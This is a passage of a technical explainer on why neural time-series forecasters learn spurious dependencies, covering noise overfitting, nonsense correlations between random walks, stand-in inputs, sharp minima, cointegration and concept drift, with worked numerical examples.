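# Spurious dependencies and limited interpretability in neural time-series forecasters

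## What is a spurious dependency in a forecasting model?

A spurious dependency is a relationship that a forecasting model relies on although it does not reflect a lasting link between the input and the target, the quantity that the model forecasts. Time-series models forecast a quantity, such as electricity demand or a share price, from its earlier values and often from related series. Statisticians traditionally chose the form of the model using what they knew about the subject. Neural networks leave more of that choice to the data. Training adjusts a network's many parameters until its output fits past outcomes, and this also determines which earlier values and related series affect the forecast. Spurious dependencies also occur in ordinary regressions, where they are easier to spot.

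### The forecasting task

A forecaster takes the most recent L values of one or more series, called the lookback window, and predicts the next H values, where H is the horizon. With hourly electricity data, L = 96 and H = 24 means using four days to predict the fifth. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (Lim and Zohren, 2020) explains that a model can reach a longer horizon by feeding its own one-step forecasts back in as inputs, which lets small errors build up, or by outputting all H values at once.

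Training usually minimises the average squared error, the mean of (y − ŷ)² over the training data, where y is the outcome and ŷ the forecast. The test data must come later than the training data, because a model trained on Thursday's data and tested on Wednesday's has seen information no real forecaster would have. Chen and Wang (2026) give an example in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, using monthly US inflation, industrial production and interest rates. They first fitted their models on data from 1960 to 2014, chose settings by forecast error up to 2019, and kept 2020 to 2024 for the test. Errors on a later period held back like this are called out-of-sample errors.

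A squared error means little without something to compare it with. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

Here rₜ is the stock return in period t, r̂ₜ is the model's forecast of it, and r̄ₜ is the average of all earlier returns. Both the forecast and the average use only data up to t − 1. An out-of-sample R² of 0.02 means the model's squared error was 2% lower than the average's. A negative value means the model did worse than the average. The R² of a regression with a constant term, by contrast, cannot be negative on the data used to fit it. For series other than returns, a common benchmark is the last observed value.

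### From a weighted sum to a transformer

In the simplest neural forecaster, each future value is a weighted sum of past ones. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, write this as X̂ = WX, where X is the lookback window of one series and W is a table of H × L weights. In the electricity example, W holds 2,304 numbers, and anyone can look up the weight on the value from seven hours ago in the forecast for three hours ahead. Their model forecasts each series, or channel, only from its own past and uses the same W for all of them. DLinear, one variant, splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, applies separate weights to each part and adds the results. It beat the transformers of its day on most standard benchmarks.

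A transformer first cuts the window into tokens, the units it compares with one another. A token can be a time step, which holds the values of all series at that time. It can also be a patch, a short run of consecutive values from one series, as in PatchTST, or the whole window of one series, as in iTransformer. The 96 hourly values above make 96 time-step tokens or four day-long patches. The choice affects what the model can learn, since whole-series tokens let it relate one series to another, while patches from a single series let it relate different stretches of that series' past. A learned map then turns each token into a vector.

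The next step is attention. From each token's vector the model computes three more vectors, a query, a key and a value, using matrices that it learns in training. Stacked as rows, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and attention returns

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d; without it, as Chen and Wang explain, almost all the weight can land on a single token, which makes the weights hard to adjust in training. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token's new vector is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Attention by itself takes no account of order, so the model also needs some marker of each token's position.

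A feed-forward layer, which is a small nonlinear network, then processes each token separately. Most transformers run several attention heads in parallel and repeat the block a few times. An output layer maps the final vectors to the H forecasts.

The linear baseline has one fixed weight for each lag, positive or negative, which it uses for every window. Attention computes new weights for each window, so the same trained transformer can draw mostly on yesterday in one window and on last week in another. This flexibility is a large part of attention's appeal, but it also means that no single table shows what the model learned. Both models are trained only to reduce squared error, so a relationship that reduced the error during the training period gets weight whether it has a physical cause or arose by chance.

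### How much there is to learn

The room for luck depends on how predictable the target is. Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, split the target Y into Ỹ, the best possible forecast from the inputs, and noise. Their illustration is tomorrow's temperature in a set of cities, with today's temperature, wind and humidity as inputs. They measure the strength of the signal by ρ, the correlation between Y and Ỹ. (Strictly this is not a ratio of signal to noise, but the two rise and fall together.)

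If Y has variance 1, then Ỹ has variance ρ² and even a perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 1 − ρ². Its out-of-sample R² against the mean is therefore ρ², which is 25% at ρ = 0.5 and 0.25% at ρ = 0.05. Garcia and Remy know ρ because they generated the data. With real series nobody observes Ỹ, and a poor result can come from a poor model or from a largely unpredictable target.

It also matters whether the series keeps behaving in the same way. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, defines a series as stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on when one observes it. Google's share price in 2015 was not stationary because its level shifted over the year, but the daily changes in price were stationary, since one month of changes looked much like another. A price that moves by an unpredictable step each day is a random walk, and random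 walks show long apparent trends that do not help predict future movements.

### Four kinds of spurious dependency

The simplest kind is a chance fit to noise. In the simplest setting of Garcia and Remy's simulations, each forecast can draw on 2,000 numbers (twenty features for each of ten series over ten days), but only ten of them matter for any one series. With 2,500 training dates, some of the other 1,990 will correlate with the target by chance, and a model that gives them weight is fitting noise that won't recur in new data. Zeng and colleagues suspected a similar problem when transformers forecast exchange rates worse than a rule that repeated the last value.

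A false link between two drifting series is harder to catch than a chance fit, because it can pass a test on later data if both trends continue through the test period. The OTexts chapter includes the price of a dozen eggs in the United States and gas production in Australia, neither of which is stationary. Two series that each trend for decades will correlate strongly even if their causes are unrelated, and a model given both may well forecast one from the other. Economists have long known this problem from ordinary regression, and Chen and Wang repeat the warning for unrelated "integrated" series, which become stationary only after one takes the changes between successive values.

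A dependency can be real for a time and then end. Campbell and Thompson forecast stock returns from the interest rate on US Treasury bills, among other predictors. They note that interest rates began to behave very differently in 1951, when an agreement between the Federal Reserve and the Treasury released the central bank from its wartime commitment to hold down the government's borrowing costs. They add that interest rates would look like better predictors of returns if their sample started later. A model trained on data from the 1940s learned the relationships of a regime, a period in which relationships stay roughly the same, that has since ended. Its fit was sound at the time, and no check on data from before 1951 could have shown that the relationships would change.

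The remaining kind is a stand-in, an input that carries nearly the same information as the true driver. Qian and Qian (2026), in *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, study it in the simple model Yₜ = αUₜ₋d + noise, where the output depends on the input d steps earlier. Suppose that U is the setting of a valve, Y is the temperature of the water downstream, and the true delay is five minutes. If a model uses the setting from six minutes ago instead, its extra squared error is α² times the average squared difference between the settings five and six minutes ago. If α is 1, the noise has variance 1, and the valve typically moves by 0.1 a minute, then the error rises from 1 to 1.01, which few people would notice. If the operators later start moving the valve by 2 units a minute, the error rises to 5.

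A stand-in can forecast well as long as it moves with the true driver, so a test period in which the two stay together will not reveal the problem. The forecasts get worse when the two stop moving together. Besides neighbouring lags, the output's own past values can act as stand-ins, taking over part of the input's role when the output depends partly on its history.

Models can also learn spurious dependencies between related series, and Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a case in road traffic in *PRELUDE*. Models that read many traffic detectors at once forecast better than models that read one. Most of this gain does not seem to depend on knowing which detectors are upstream of which, although the natural explanation is that congestion upstream gives warning of congestion downstream. In seven trained models, they replaced each detector's own set of weights on the other detectors with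 one set shared by all at forecasting time, which should remove that knowledge. All seven models kept most of the gain. One of them, CGTFra, does select different sources for each detector, but it still kept 94% of the gain when a plain average over all the others replaced its selection.

The models had mostly learned the commuting pattern, which every detector shows. In iTransformer, the information gathered from other detectors responded about 126 times more strongly to a change at all detectors together than to the same change at the single most useful one; a plain average over the 169 other detectors would give a ratio of 169. An accident on one road, which reaches only a few detectors after a delay, barely affects such an average. Song and colleagues use the term "spurious dependency" only for this pattern, in which an apparent link between particular series is really a component that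 all of them share. This case is mild because the commuting pattern is real and useful. The error is to conclude that because the model gains from other detectors, it has identified which ones matter.

### What the model uses and what drives the series

Interpretability covers both what the model uses and what drives the series. In the valve example, the model uses the setting from six minutes ago, but the series depends on the setting from five minutes ago. Neither fact can be inferred from the forecast error.

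*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds to every possible subset of the others. Calculating what an input adds requires filling in values for the inputs left out of the subset. If these values are chosen without regard to the known inputs, the five-minute setting gets no credit, because the model doesn't use it. If they are limited to values that tend to occur with the known inputs, the five-minute setting gets substantial credit, because it almost determines the six-minute setting. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, because a lender explaining a credit decision needs to describe the model, while a biologist looking for genes needs to describe the data.

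*ExplainerPFN* (2026), a paper on estimating such attributions without access to the model, describes a drawback of each choice: the first probes the model with combinations of inputs that never occur in practice, and the second inherits any errors in the estimate of how inputs occur together. Attributions that are true to the data also fail to identify which of the valve's two delays is at work, because they spread credit over both.

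Saying what drives a series is a causal claim. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods measure association and support causal readings only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even more rarely. Economists use a notion between association and causation, called Granger causality, in which the history of one series improves the forecast of another given all the other data in use. Chen and Wang point out that attention weights do not measure even Granger causality, and that Granger causality does not give the effect of an intervention. For example, past interest rates may help to forecast inflation without revealing what a rate rise would do to it.

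An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model uses, whether or not the model is right. The valve model uses a six-minute delay, so a faithful explanation gives six minutes, even though the plant's delay is five. An engineer who reads that explanation as a description of the plant will get the delay wrong. An explanation that gave five minutes would be right about the plant but wrong about the model, and the engineer would have no warning of what happens when the valve starts to move quickly.

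## How does noise become a learned pattern?

Noise becomes a learned pattern when a model has enough freedom to fit random variation in its training data. Garcia and Remy calculate how much this increases error on new data for least-squares regression, which chooses the weights that minimize squared error on the training data. Neural forecasters overfit for similar reasons, although nobody has an equally exact formula for them.

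### The calculation for linear regression

As before, the target has variance 1. The best possible forecast Ỹ accounts for ρ² of that variance, and noise accounts for the rest. Suppose Ỹ is a weighted sum of p independent inputs, each with variance 1, and the regression estimates the p weights from n training days. The ratio γ = p/n is the number of inputs per training day.

The estimated weights equal the true weights plus an error that comes entirely from the noise:

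β̂ = β + √(1 − ρ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀZ

Here β holds the true weights, X is the n × p table of training inputs, and Z is the training noise, scaled to variance 1. On a new day the regression multiplies the new inputs by β̂, so its forecast is Ỹ plus an extra term equal to the new inputs multiplied by the errors in the weights. The variance of this extra term is (1 − ρ²) times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. In large samples that sum approaches γ/(1 − γ), which equals p/(n − p). Roughly, estimating p weights uses up p days of data, the other n − p days determine how precise each weight is, and the p errors add up in the forecast.

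The stray term is unrelated to Ỹ, so the covariance between the regression's forecast and Ỹ is ρ², while the forecast's variance is ρ² + (1 − ρ²)γ/(1 − γ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the expected out-of-sample correlation between the fitted forecast and the best possible one:

C = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)γ/(1 − γ))

The derivation assumes independent Gaussian inputs, independent noise, γ below 1 and true weights that never change. Correlation between inputs on the same day does not matter, because a least-squares forecast stays the same when the inputs are replaced by linear combinations of them. Dependence from one day to the next matters more, and it is common in real series.

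Garcia and Remy's simulations use 2,000 inputs and 2,500 training days, so γ is 0.8, γ/(1 − γ) is 4, and the stray term has four times the variance of the noise. The table gives the results for several signal strengths. Its last column repeats the calculation for a regression that uses only the ten inputs that matter.

| ρ | R² of the best possible forecast | Out-of-sample R² of the regression | C with all 2,000 inputs | C with the ten useful inputs |
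|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | −4.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | −3.99 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −3.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −2.75 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

The same regression looks excellent on the training data. Least squares with 2,000 inputs can reproduce any pattern in a 2,000-dimensional subspace of the 2,500-dimensional space of training outcomes, and on average 80% of the variance of pure noise lies in that subspace. A regression on pure noise would therefore have an in-sample R² of about 80%, but its squared error on new days would be five times the error from always predicting the mean.

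Most of the damage comes from the 1,990 useless inputs. If ten inputs share the signal equally at ρ = 0.02, each has a true weight of about 0.006, while the typical error in an estimated weight is 0.045, so the regression cannot separate the useful weights from the others. More data would help, but with all 2,000 inputs, reaching a correlation of 0.5 at ρ = 0.02 would take about 1.7 million days of data. Garcia and Remy use C as a baseline for their transformers, which beat it in most of their tests but fell far short of the best possible forecast when ρ was a few percent.

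### What replaces the parameter count

The ratio p/n does not carry over directly to a neural network, which may have more parameters than training examples. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, use a more general quantity. Many methods produce each forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. A plain average gives each outcome a weight of 1/n, while least squares uses weights that vary from day to day. Noise in the past outcomes enters the forecast through these weights, so the variance of the noise in the forecast equals the variance of the original noise multiplied by the sum of the squared weights.

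The limits-to-learning gap, written L here, is the average of this sum over the test period. An average of 2,500 past days has L = 1/2,500. The regression above has L = γ/(1 − γ) = 4, so it amplifies noise that the average nearly eliminates. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, has a smaller L. The penalty barely affects directions in which the inputs vary a lot, but it suppresses directions in which they vary little, so each of those counts as only a fraction of a parameter.

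According to a theoretical result, a very wide neural network trained by gradient descent makes approximately the same forecasts as a linear method. That method has one input per parameter, the gradient, which measures how much the forecast would move if the parameter changed slightly. p is then replaced by the number of distinct ways in which parameter changes can move the forecasts, with less weight on the ways that training uses little. Two parameters that always move the forecast in the same way count as one.

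This is an approximation for a transformer of ordinary size, because the gradients change as the model learns from the outcomes, so the inputs alone do not determine the weights on past outcomes. L helps explain why a raw parameter count misleads, but it is not an exact equivalent of C for a transformer.

### Why attention does not ignore useless inputs

Softmax gives every token a positive weight, even a useless one. Suppose attention compares the ten days in Garcia and Remy's window and only one of them matters. If that day's score exceeds each of the others by 2, it gets 45% of the weight and the nine useless days share 55%. The gap would have to be about 6.8 for the nine to share less than 1%. The model must also learn the gap from the same noisy data, and at low ρ the scores are partly noise.

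If no day in the window is useful, the head still has to give the days weights that sum to one. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) treats this inability to attend to nothing as a basic gap in softmax attention. A network can compensate with value vectors close to zero for useless tokens, but it has to learn these from the data too.

In language models, *Why Attend to Everything?* (2026) reports that restricting attention to groups of related tokens gave better results than full attention. It attributes this to the small amount of noise that each irrelevant token adds, which accumulates over twelve layers and twelve heads. It likens the restriction to an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of weak inputs in a regression to exactly zero. *Softpick* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a variant that can return exact zeros. Neither result concerns time series, where the signal is often much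 weaker than in text.

Training may also reduce the leakage to useless tokens. According to *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), gradient training tends to concentrate softmax weights on a few items. This helps only if those are the right tokens. With 2,500 noisy days, the weight can instead settle on a token that correlated with the target by chance.

### Sharp minima

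In *SAMformer*, Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) generated data from a linear rule, Y = XW + noise, with seven channels, a lookback window of 512 steps and a horizon of 96. They trained a one-layer transformer on this data, and it overfitted badly even though it could in principle represent the rule. When they froze the attention matrices at random values and trained only the output layer, the validation error fell, though not to the level of least squares. By their count the fully trained version has only 2% more parameters, and changing the optimiser or learning rate did not help, so they attributed the overfitting to the trainability of attention rather than its size.

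The formula for C supports part of this argument. Every channel follows the same rule, so 10,000 training examples provide 70,000 rows for 512 inputs. That makes γ about 0.007, and least squares would lose almost nothing, so a shortage of data is not the explanation.

Ilbert and colleagues attributed this to training ending in a sharp minimum, a point where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change a little. They measured sharpness by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A step of length ε in the worst direction raises the loss by about ½λε². New data shift the loss surface slightly, and near a sharp minimum even a slight shift can raise the model's loss substantially. The transformer's λ was about 10,000 times that of the same model trained by a method that avoids sharp minima. The transformer's attention matrix was also close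 to the identity after one pass through the data, so each channel attended almost only to itself, and the matrix hardly changed afterwards.

The remedy was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the parameters that would raise the training loss most, computes the gradient at the changed parameters, and uses it to update the original ones. With SAM, the transformer recovered the linear rule. Spreading the attention weights more evenly did not lead it to recover the rule, which suggests that concentrated attention was not the main problem. On eight real data sets, SAM cut the transformer's error by about 17% on average.

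This result is limited evidence about weak signals. If the entries of W are standard normal, the signal in the artificial data has about 512 times the variance of the noise, so the transformer failed with hardly any noise to fit. That failure differs from the one in the table above, and a noisy series could suffer from both. SAM also reduced the error of TSMixer, a forecaster without attention, by nearly 10%, so part of the gain is unrelated to attention.

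Later forecasters, including *PSformer* (2024) and *SETTer* (2026), adopted the method. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) replaced SAMformer's attention matrix with a plain average, the identity, or zeros. Across five data sets, the error changed by no more than about 2%, and it sometimes fell. This conflicts with Ilbert and colleagues' report that learned attention clearly beat a fixed identity matrix. If Liang and colleagues are right, SAM mostly kept attention from making forecasts worse.

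Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape*, extend the sharp-minimum account to time-series foundation models, large forecasters pre-trained on many data sets. Further training of all the weights on a new data set gave the lowest training loss, but a higher test loss than training the same model from scratch. Averaging the pre-trained weights with those of a randomly initialised copy before the further training improved all eight models they tried. They attribute this to a smoother loss surface. The averaging also dilutes what the model learned in pre-training, including any patterns specific to the old data, which could explain some of the gain independently of sharpness.

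Sharpness is hard to measure. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) warns that the usual plots of loss surfaces are two-dimensional projections of a space with a vast number of dimensions. The eigenvalue λ can also change when the forecasts don't. In SAMformer's model, the attention output passes through two weight matrices in succession, and multiplying one by ten while dividing the other by ten alters λ but leaves every forecast unchanged. SAM's effect on test error is solid evidence that it helps, but the evidence that flatness is the reason is weaker.

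### What gradient descent learns first

Gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others, as linear regression again shows. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηv. With η = 0.1, twenty steps leave 12% of the error in a direction with variance 1, but 98% in a direction with variance 0.01. Stopping early therefore works much like a ridge penalty, since it keeps the high-variance patterns and leaves out most of the rest. The learning order depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction, not on whether a pattern reflects a cause.

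In many time series, the large variation is slow, such as a trend or a seasonal swing. In *FreIE*, Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) split the errors of ten forecasters by frequency on ETTh2, a standard data set of electricity transformer readings. For nine of the ten, the error was largest in the upper half of the frequencies. One of the nine was DLinear, a linear model, so the effect does not require a nonlinear network. The exception, TimesNet, fitted the high frequencies closely, which Sun and colleagues call overfitting, yet it had the fourth-lowest forecast error of the ten. These errors were measured after training, and fast movements may be harder to predict, so the comparison alone does not show whether forecasters learn slow patterns before fast ones.

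Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, found a similar bias toward slow patterns in attention. They trained versions of Chronos-Bolt, a time-series foundation model, with one-value and sixteen-value patches, and gave them a signal that combined a slow and a fast wave. The version with sixteen-value patches largely missed the fast wave. Its embedding placed slow and fast patches in nearly separate parts of the model's internal space, and the slow ones dominated the attention scores. This bias helps when fast movements are mostly noise, but hurts in chaotic systems, where small fast movements determine what happens later.

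A preference for simple patterns can also lead a model to use inputs that merely correlate with the true cause. In the valve example, if the settings from five and six minutes ago have a correlation of 0.9 and only the five-minute setting matters, least squares with unlimited data gives them weights of 1 and 0. A ridge penalty of 0.1, on inputs of variance 1, changes the weights to about 0.73 and 0.23, because it penalises two moderate weights less than one large weight.

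In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study regression on inputs that contain a core feature, which determines the target, and a spurious feature, which merely correlates with it. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated draw and checking whether the prediction still correlates with the original target. They prove that the expected reliance is zero without a regularization penalty and positive with one. The penalty that gives the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance is still rising. Reliance can also be greater when the spurious feature is simple, meaning that most of its variation lies in a few directions.

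So the standard penalty against fitting noise makes a model rely more on stand-ins, which improves its score on ordinary test data. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a very large model can behave as if it had such a penalty even without one. They prove this for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, and confirm the pattern in experiments on artificial data and images, but they did not test time series.

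### Models that overfit and still forecast well

Fitting the training noise perfectly does not always ruin a model's forecasts. Suppose the regression above had 20,000 inputs instead of 2,000, with the extra 18,000 irrelevant. Many sets of weights would then fit the training data exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squares has a stray variance of 1/(γ − 1) times the noise variance, or about 0.14 times instead of four. At ρ = 0.02, the out-of-sample R² improves from −4.0 to −0.14, but the correlation with the best possible forecast drops from 0.010 to 0.007. The extra inputs absorb the noise and pull the forecasts towards zero, which reduces the errors but does not help the model detect the signal.

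Attention can memorise noise in a similar way. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) studies a classifier whose inputs contain one informative token and several noisy ones. The model can use the noisy tokens to memorise wrongly labelled examples and still classify new ones correctly. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) reaches a similar result for the attention weights alone. Both results depend on the signal-to-noise ratio, and the single-head result requires that ratio to be large enough. The ratio compares token sizes, so it does not translate directly into ρ, but the requirement is a reason to doubt that memorising noise is harmless when signals are very weak.

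### What a poor score leaves open

Chen, Kelly and Malamud offer a partial way to tell whether a poor score comes from the model or from an unpredictable target. They show that a method's expected squared error on new data is at least the variance of the noise multiplied by 1 + L. Rearranged, this gives a lower bound on R²*, the R² of a forecaster who knew the true relationship:

R²* ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L)

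Here R² is the method's out-of-sample score. In the regression example, L = 4 and the score at ρ = 0.5 was −2.75, so the bound is (−2.75 + 4)/5 = 0.25, which equals ρ². A regression on pure noise would have scored −4, giving a bound of zero. The score of −2.75 is therefore evidence of a strong signal that the regression had too little data to learn, even though it looks like complete failure.

They applied the bound to monthly US financial series, training on data up to 1989 and testing on data from 1990 to 2024. For the Treasury bill rate, the bound was 10%, and their best model reached 10%. For stock market returns, the bound was 9% or 19%, depending on how they transformed the inputs, and their best model reached 2%. They conclude that returns may be far more predictable than existing models suggest. Economists dispute whether complex models of stock returns capture any of this predictability.

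The bound for returns may be too high. Chen, Kelly and Malamud report the highest value they found across models of many sizes, so the actual confidence is below the stated 95%. The method also assumes that the noise has the same variance in training and testing. If the training noise in the regression example had 10% less variance, pure noise would score −3.6 instead of −4, and the bound would be 8% even though nothing was predictable. To guard against this, Chen, Kelly and Malamud rescale each series by its recent volatility, and in simulations with changing volatility their confidence bound stayed below the true value. But market volatility changed a great deal between 1933 and 2024, and a small difference in variance left after rescaling would matter most where L is large.

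## Why do drifting series produce relationships that fail later?

A relationship between drifting series can fail later for two reasons. The series may be unrelated and have moved together for a while by chance, or they may be related in a way that changes over time. Statisticians have studied the first case for a century, mostly with random walks.

### Two unrelated random walks

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) begins with the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate, which both fell from 1866 to 1911. Their yearly figures had a correlation of 0.95. If the 46 years were independent observations, the correlation between two unrelated quantities would have a standard error of 0.147, so chance would almost never produce a value that high. Yule considered and dismissed the explanation that the progress of science had lowered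 both. The standard error was misleading because it assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, but both series fell for years at a time.

Yule made 600 pairs of random walks, each ten values long, by adding up numbers drawn at random. The correlations between paired walks had a standard deviation of 0.51 around zero, compared with 0.32 for samples of ten independent numbers. Yule also built series whose successive changes resembled one another, so that a rise tended to follow a rise. Among those, 58% of the correlations were above 0.8 or below −0.8. Yule concluded that only this last type tends to produce nonsense correlations, and that correlations between plain random walks merely scatter more widely than the formula for independent values predicts.

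Granger and Newbold (1974) showed in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that this extra scatter makes a significance test unreliable. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. They divided the estimated slope by its standard error to get the t-statistic, which should exceed 2 in size about 5% of the time when there is no relationship. It exceeded 2 in about three-quarters of the regressions. Its average size was 4.5, where 0.8 would be normal, and they estimated that a researcher would need a threshold of 11.2 instead of 2 to keep false positives at 5%.

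Adding more unrelated series made false findings more common. In a second set of simulations, a test of the whole regression gave a false positive 76% of the time with one unrelated random walk as input and 96% of the time with five. The average R², adjusted for the number of inputs, rose from 0.26 to 0.59. According to *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*, economists re-assessed many of their earlier results in response.

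### Why a longer series does not help

When two unrelated series drift, more data does not expose the chance relationship between them as it normally would. The estimated slope never settles at its true value of zero, and the t-statistic grows without limit as the series get longer. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (Wu, You and Zou, 2016) credits Phillips (1986) with the first rigorous explanation of this.

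A rough calculation shows why. Let x and y be two independent walks of length n, measured from their averages. The estimated slope is Σxy/Σx². A walk with steps of size 1 typically strays about √n from its start, so Σx² has n terms of size about n and grows like n². Walks also stay on one side of their average for long stretches, so the products in Σxy don't mostly cancel as they would for independent noise, and the size of Σxy also grows like n². The slope is therefore a ratio of two quantities of the same order, and it remains random however long the series is.

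The standard error, meanwhile, shrinks like 1/√n, because it is the typical residual, which grows like √n, divided by the square root of Σx², which grows like n. The t-statistic therefore grows like √n. Scaling up Granger and Newbold's average t-statistic of 4.5 at 50 observations gives about 45 at 5,000.

Granger and Newbold recommended checking the residuals for warning signs with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is the sum of squared changes between successive residuals divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is close to 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each resembles the last. It averaged 0.32 in their regressions of one random walk on another. They concluded that a regression with a low value is misspecified, however high its R².

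Series can produce false relationships without being random walks. Suppose two independent series are stationary, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. Granger and Newbold cite a formula by Kendall under which the variance of their correlation is (1 + 0.9²)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 9.5, times the usual value. Fifty observations are then about as informative about the relationship as five independent ones. The usual standard error is too small by a factor of about 3.1, so a test that uses it should find a false relationship 53% of the time. Wu and colleagues simulated this case with 10,000 observations and also got 53%. In this milder case, longer series do bring the correlation itself towards zero.

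Shared trends produce false relationships even more often. Wu and colleagues found one in at least 98% of samples when both of their simulated series rose by 0.2 a step. Adding time as an input and correcting for the dependence between successive errors brought the rate back down to 4–7%.

### Differencing and cointegration

The standard precaution is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous value. The changes of a random walk are independent noise, so the ordinary test works on them. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing cut the rate of false findings to between 2% and 10%. They also cite Sheppard, who regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and one category of spending. The adjusted R² was 0.99 on the original values and −0.03 on the changes.

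Differencing removes information about where the series stand relative to each other, and Granger and Newbold did not present it as a universal solution. According to *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (2024), economists disliked losing information about long-run movements, and Granger introduced cointegration in 1981, probably in response.

Two series are cointegrated if each wanders but some combination of them is stationary. Take the price of the same grade of oil in two ports. Each price may follow something close to a random walk, but if the gap between them grows too wide, traders ship oil to the dearer port until the gap closes. The gap is the stationary combination. An error-correction model adds it to a regression on changes:

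Δyₜ = α(yₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁) + effects of recent changes + noise

Here y and x are the two prices, Δy is the change in y, and α is the speed of correction. If α is −0.2 and y is 5 dollars above x, this term lowers the predicted change in y by 1 dollar. A model given only the last few changes cannot make this correction, because today's gap depends on every earlier change in both prices.

Chen and Wang warn that neural forecasters run the same risk when their inputs or preprocessing discard the levels. A flexible network that receives the levels may learn the correction on its own.

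The Engle–Granger test distinguishes cointegration from a spurious regression. The researcher regresses one level on the other, then regresses the change in the residual on the residual's previous value. A clearly negative coefficient means the residual tends to return to zero. A coefficient near zero means the residual wanders, as it does when the two series are unrelated. The test needs a stricter threshold than usual because the first regression finds the combination with the smallest residuals.

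The cointegration test also has to be run on levels. *Why Bahar and Hausmann Tell Us Nothing About Venezuelan Migration Flows* (2025) describes a study in which researchers ran it on differences. Differenced random walks are stationary whether or not the original series are related, so the residuals are stationary too. In large samples, this version of the test almost always indicates cointegration when none exists.

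### Do neural forecasters make the same error?

Unlike Granger and Newbold's regression, a neural forecaster usually has the target's own recent values in its lookback window. Estima, a maker of econometric software, notes that regressions with lags generally avoid spurious regression. Once the model has the last value of a random walk, only the next step remains to be explained, and these steps do not wander over time. An unrelated series then adds little to the forecast, and the weight on it shrinks as data accumulate.

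This protection weakens at long horizons. With hourly data and H = 96, the outcomes of two successive training examples share 95 of their 96 hours, so a record of 10,000 hours supplies nearly 10,000 training examples but only about 104 non-overlapping outcomes. The errors of neighbouring examples are then strongly correlated, and a chance resemblance between two slow-moving series can look far better supported than it is.

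A direct test would train forecasters on independent random walks and measure how much each forecast depends on the other series. The closest evidence is less direct. *TimeBridge* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformer with two attention stages, the first for short-run movements and the second for long-run ones. The first stage normally compares patches within a single series. Letting it also compare patches across series raised the squared error by 1% to 5% on four data sets covering weather, solar power, electricity use and road traffic.

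Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to severe spurious regression. Ordinary overfitting to noise would have the same effect, because the change also gives the model more inputs to choose from. The experiment shows that short-run links between series did not help this model on these data, but it cannot show whether drift was the reason.

### When a real relationship changes

A relationship can also be genuine during training and different afterwards. The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y factors into two parts:

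P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), which gives the model unfamiliar inputs but leaves the rule connecting them to the outcome unchanged. A change in that rule, P(y | x), is called posterior drift or concept drift.

Suppose that x is the temperature in a town, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and y is electricity demand, measured from its average. In the training years people use electricity for heating, and y = −0.5x + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Then the town switches to gas heating and buys air conditioners, and the relationship becomes y = 0.5x + noise. A model with plenty of training data learns the coefficient −0.5 and has an R² of 20%. In the later period its mean squared error is 2, of which 1 comes from the noise and (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1 from the wrong coefficient. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.25, so the model's out-of-sample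 R² is −60%. The distribution of temperatures has not changed, so a check on the inputs would not detect the problem.

If the coefficient had stayed at −0.5 and the variance of temperature had risen to 4, the squared error would have stayed at 1. A neural network might still forecast badly in that case, because training did not determine its output at temperatures absent from the training data.

Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, work out the cost for linear models with many inputs. When the inputs are independent with variance 1, there are fewer inputs than training observations and the model sees every relevant input, the expected squared error beyond the noise approaches

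σ²c/(1 − c) + ‖β_test − β_train‖²

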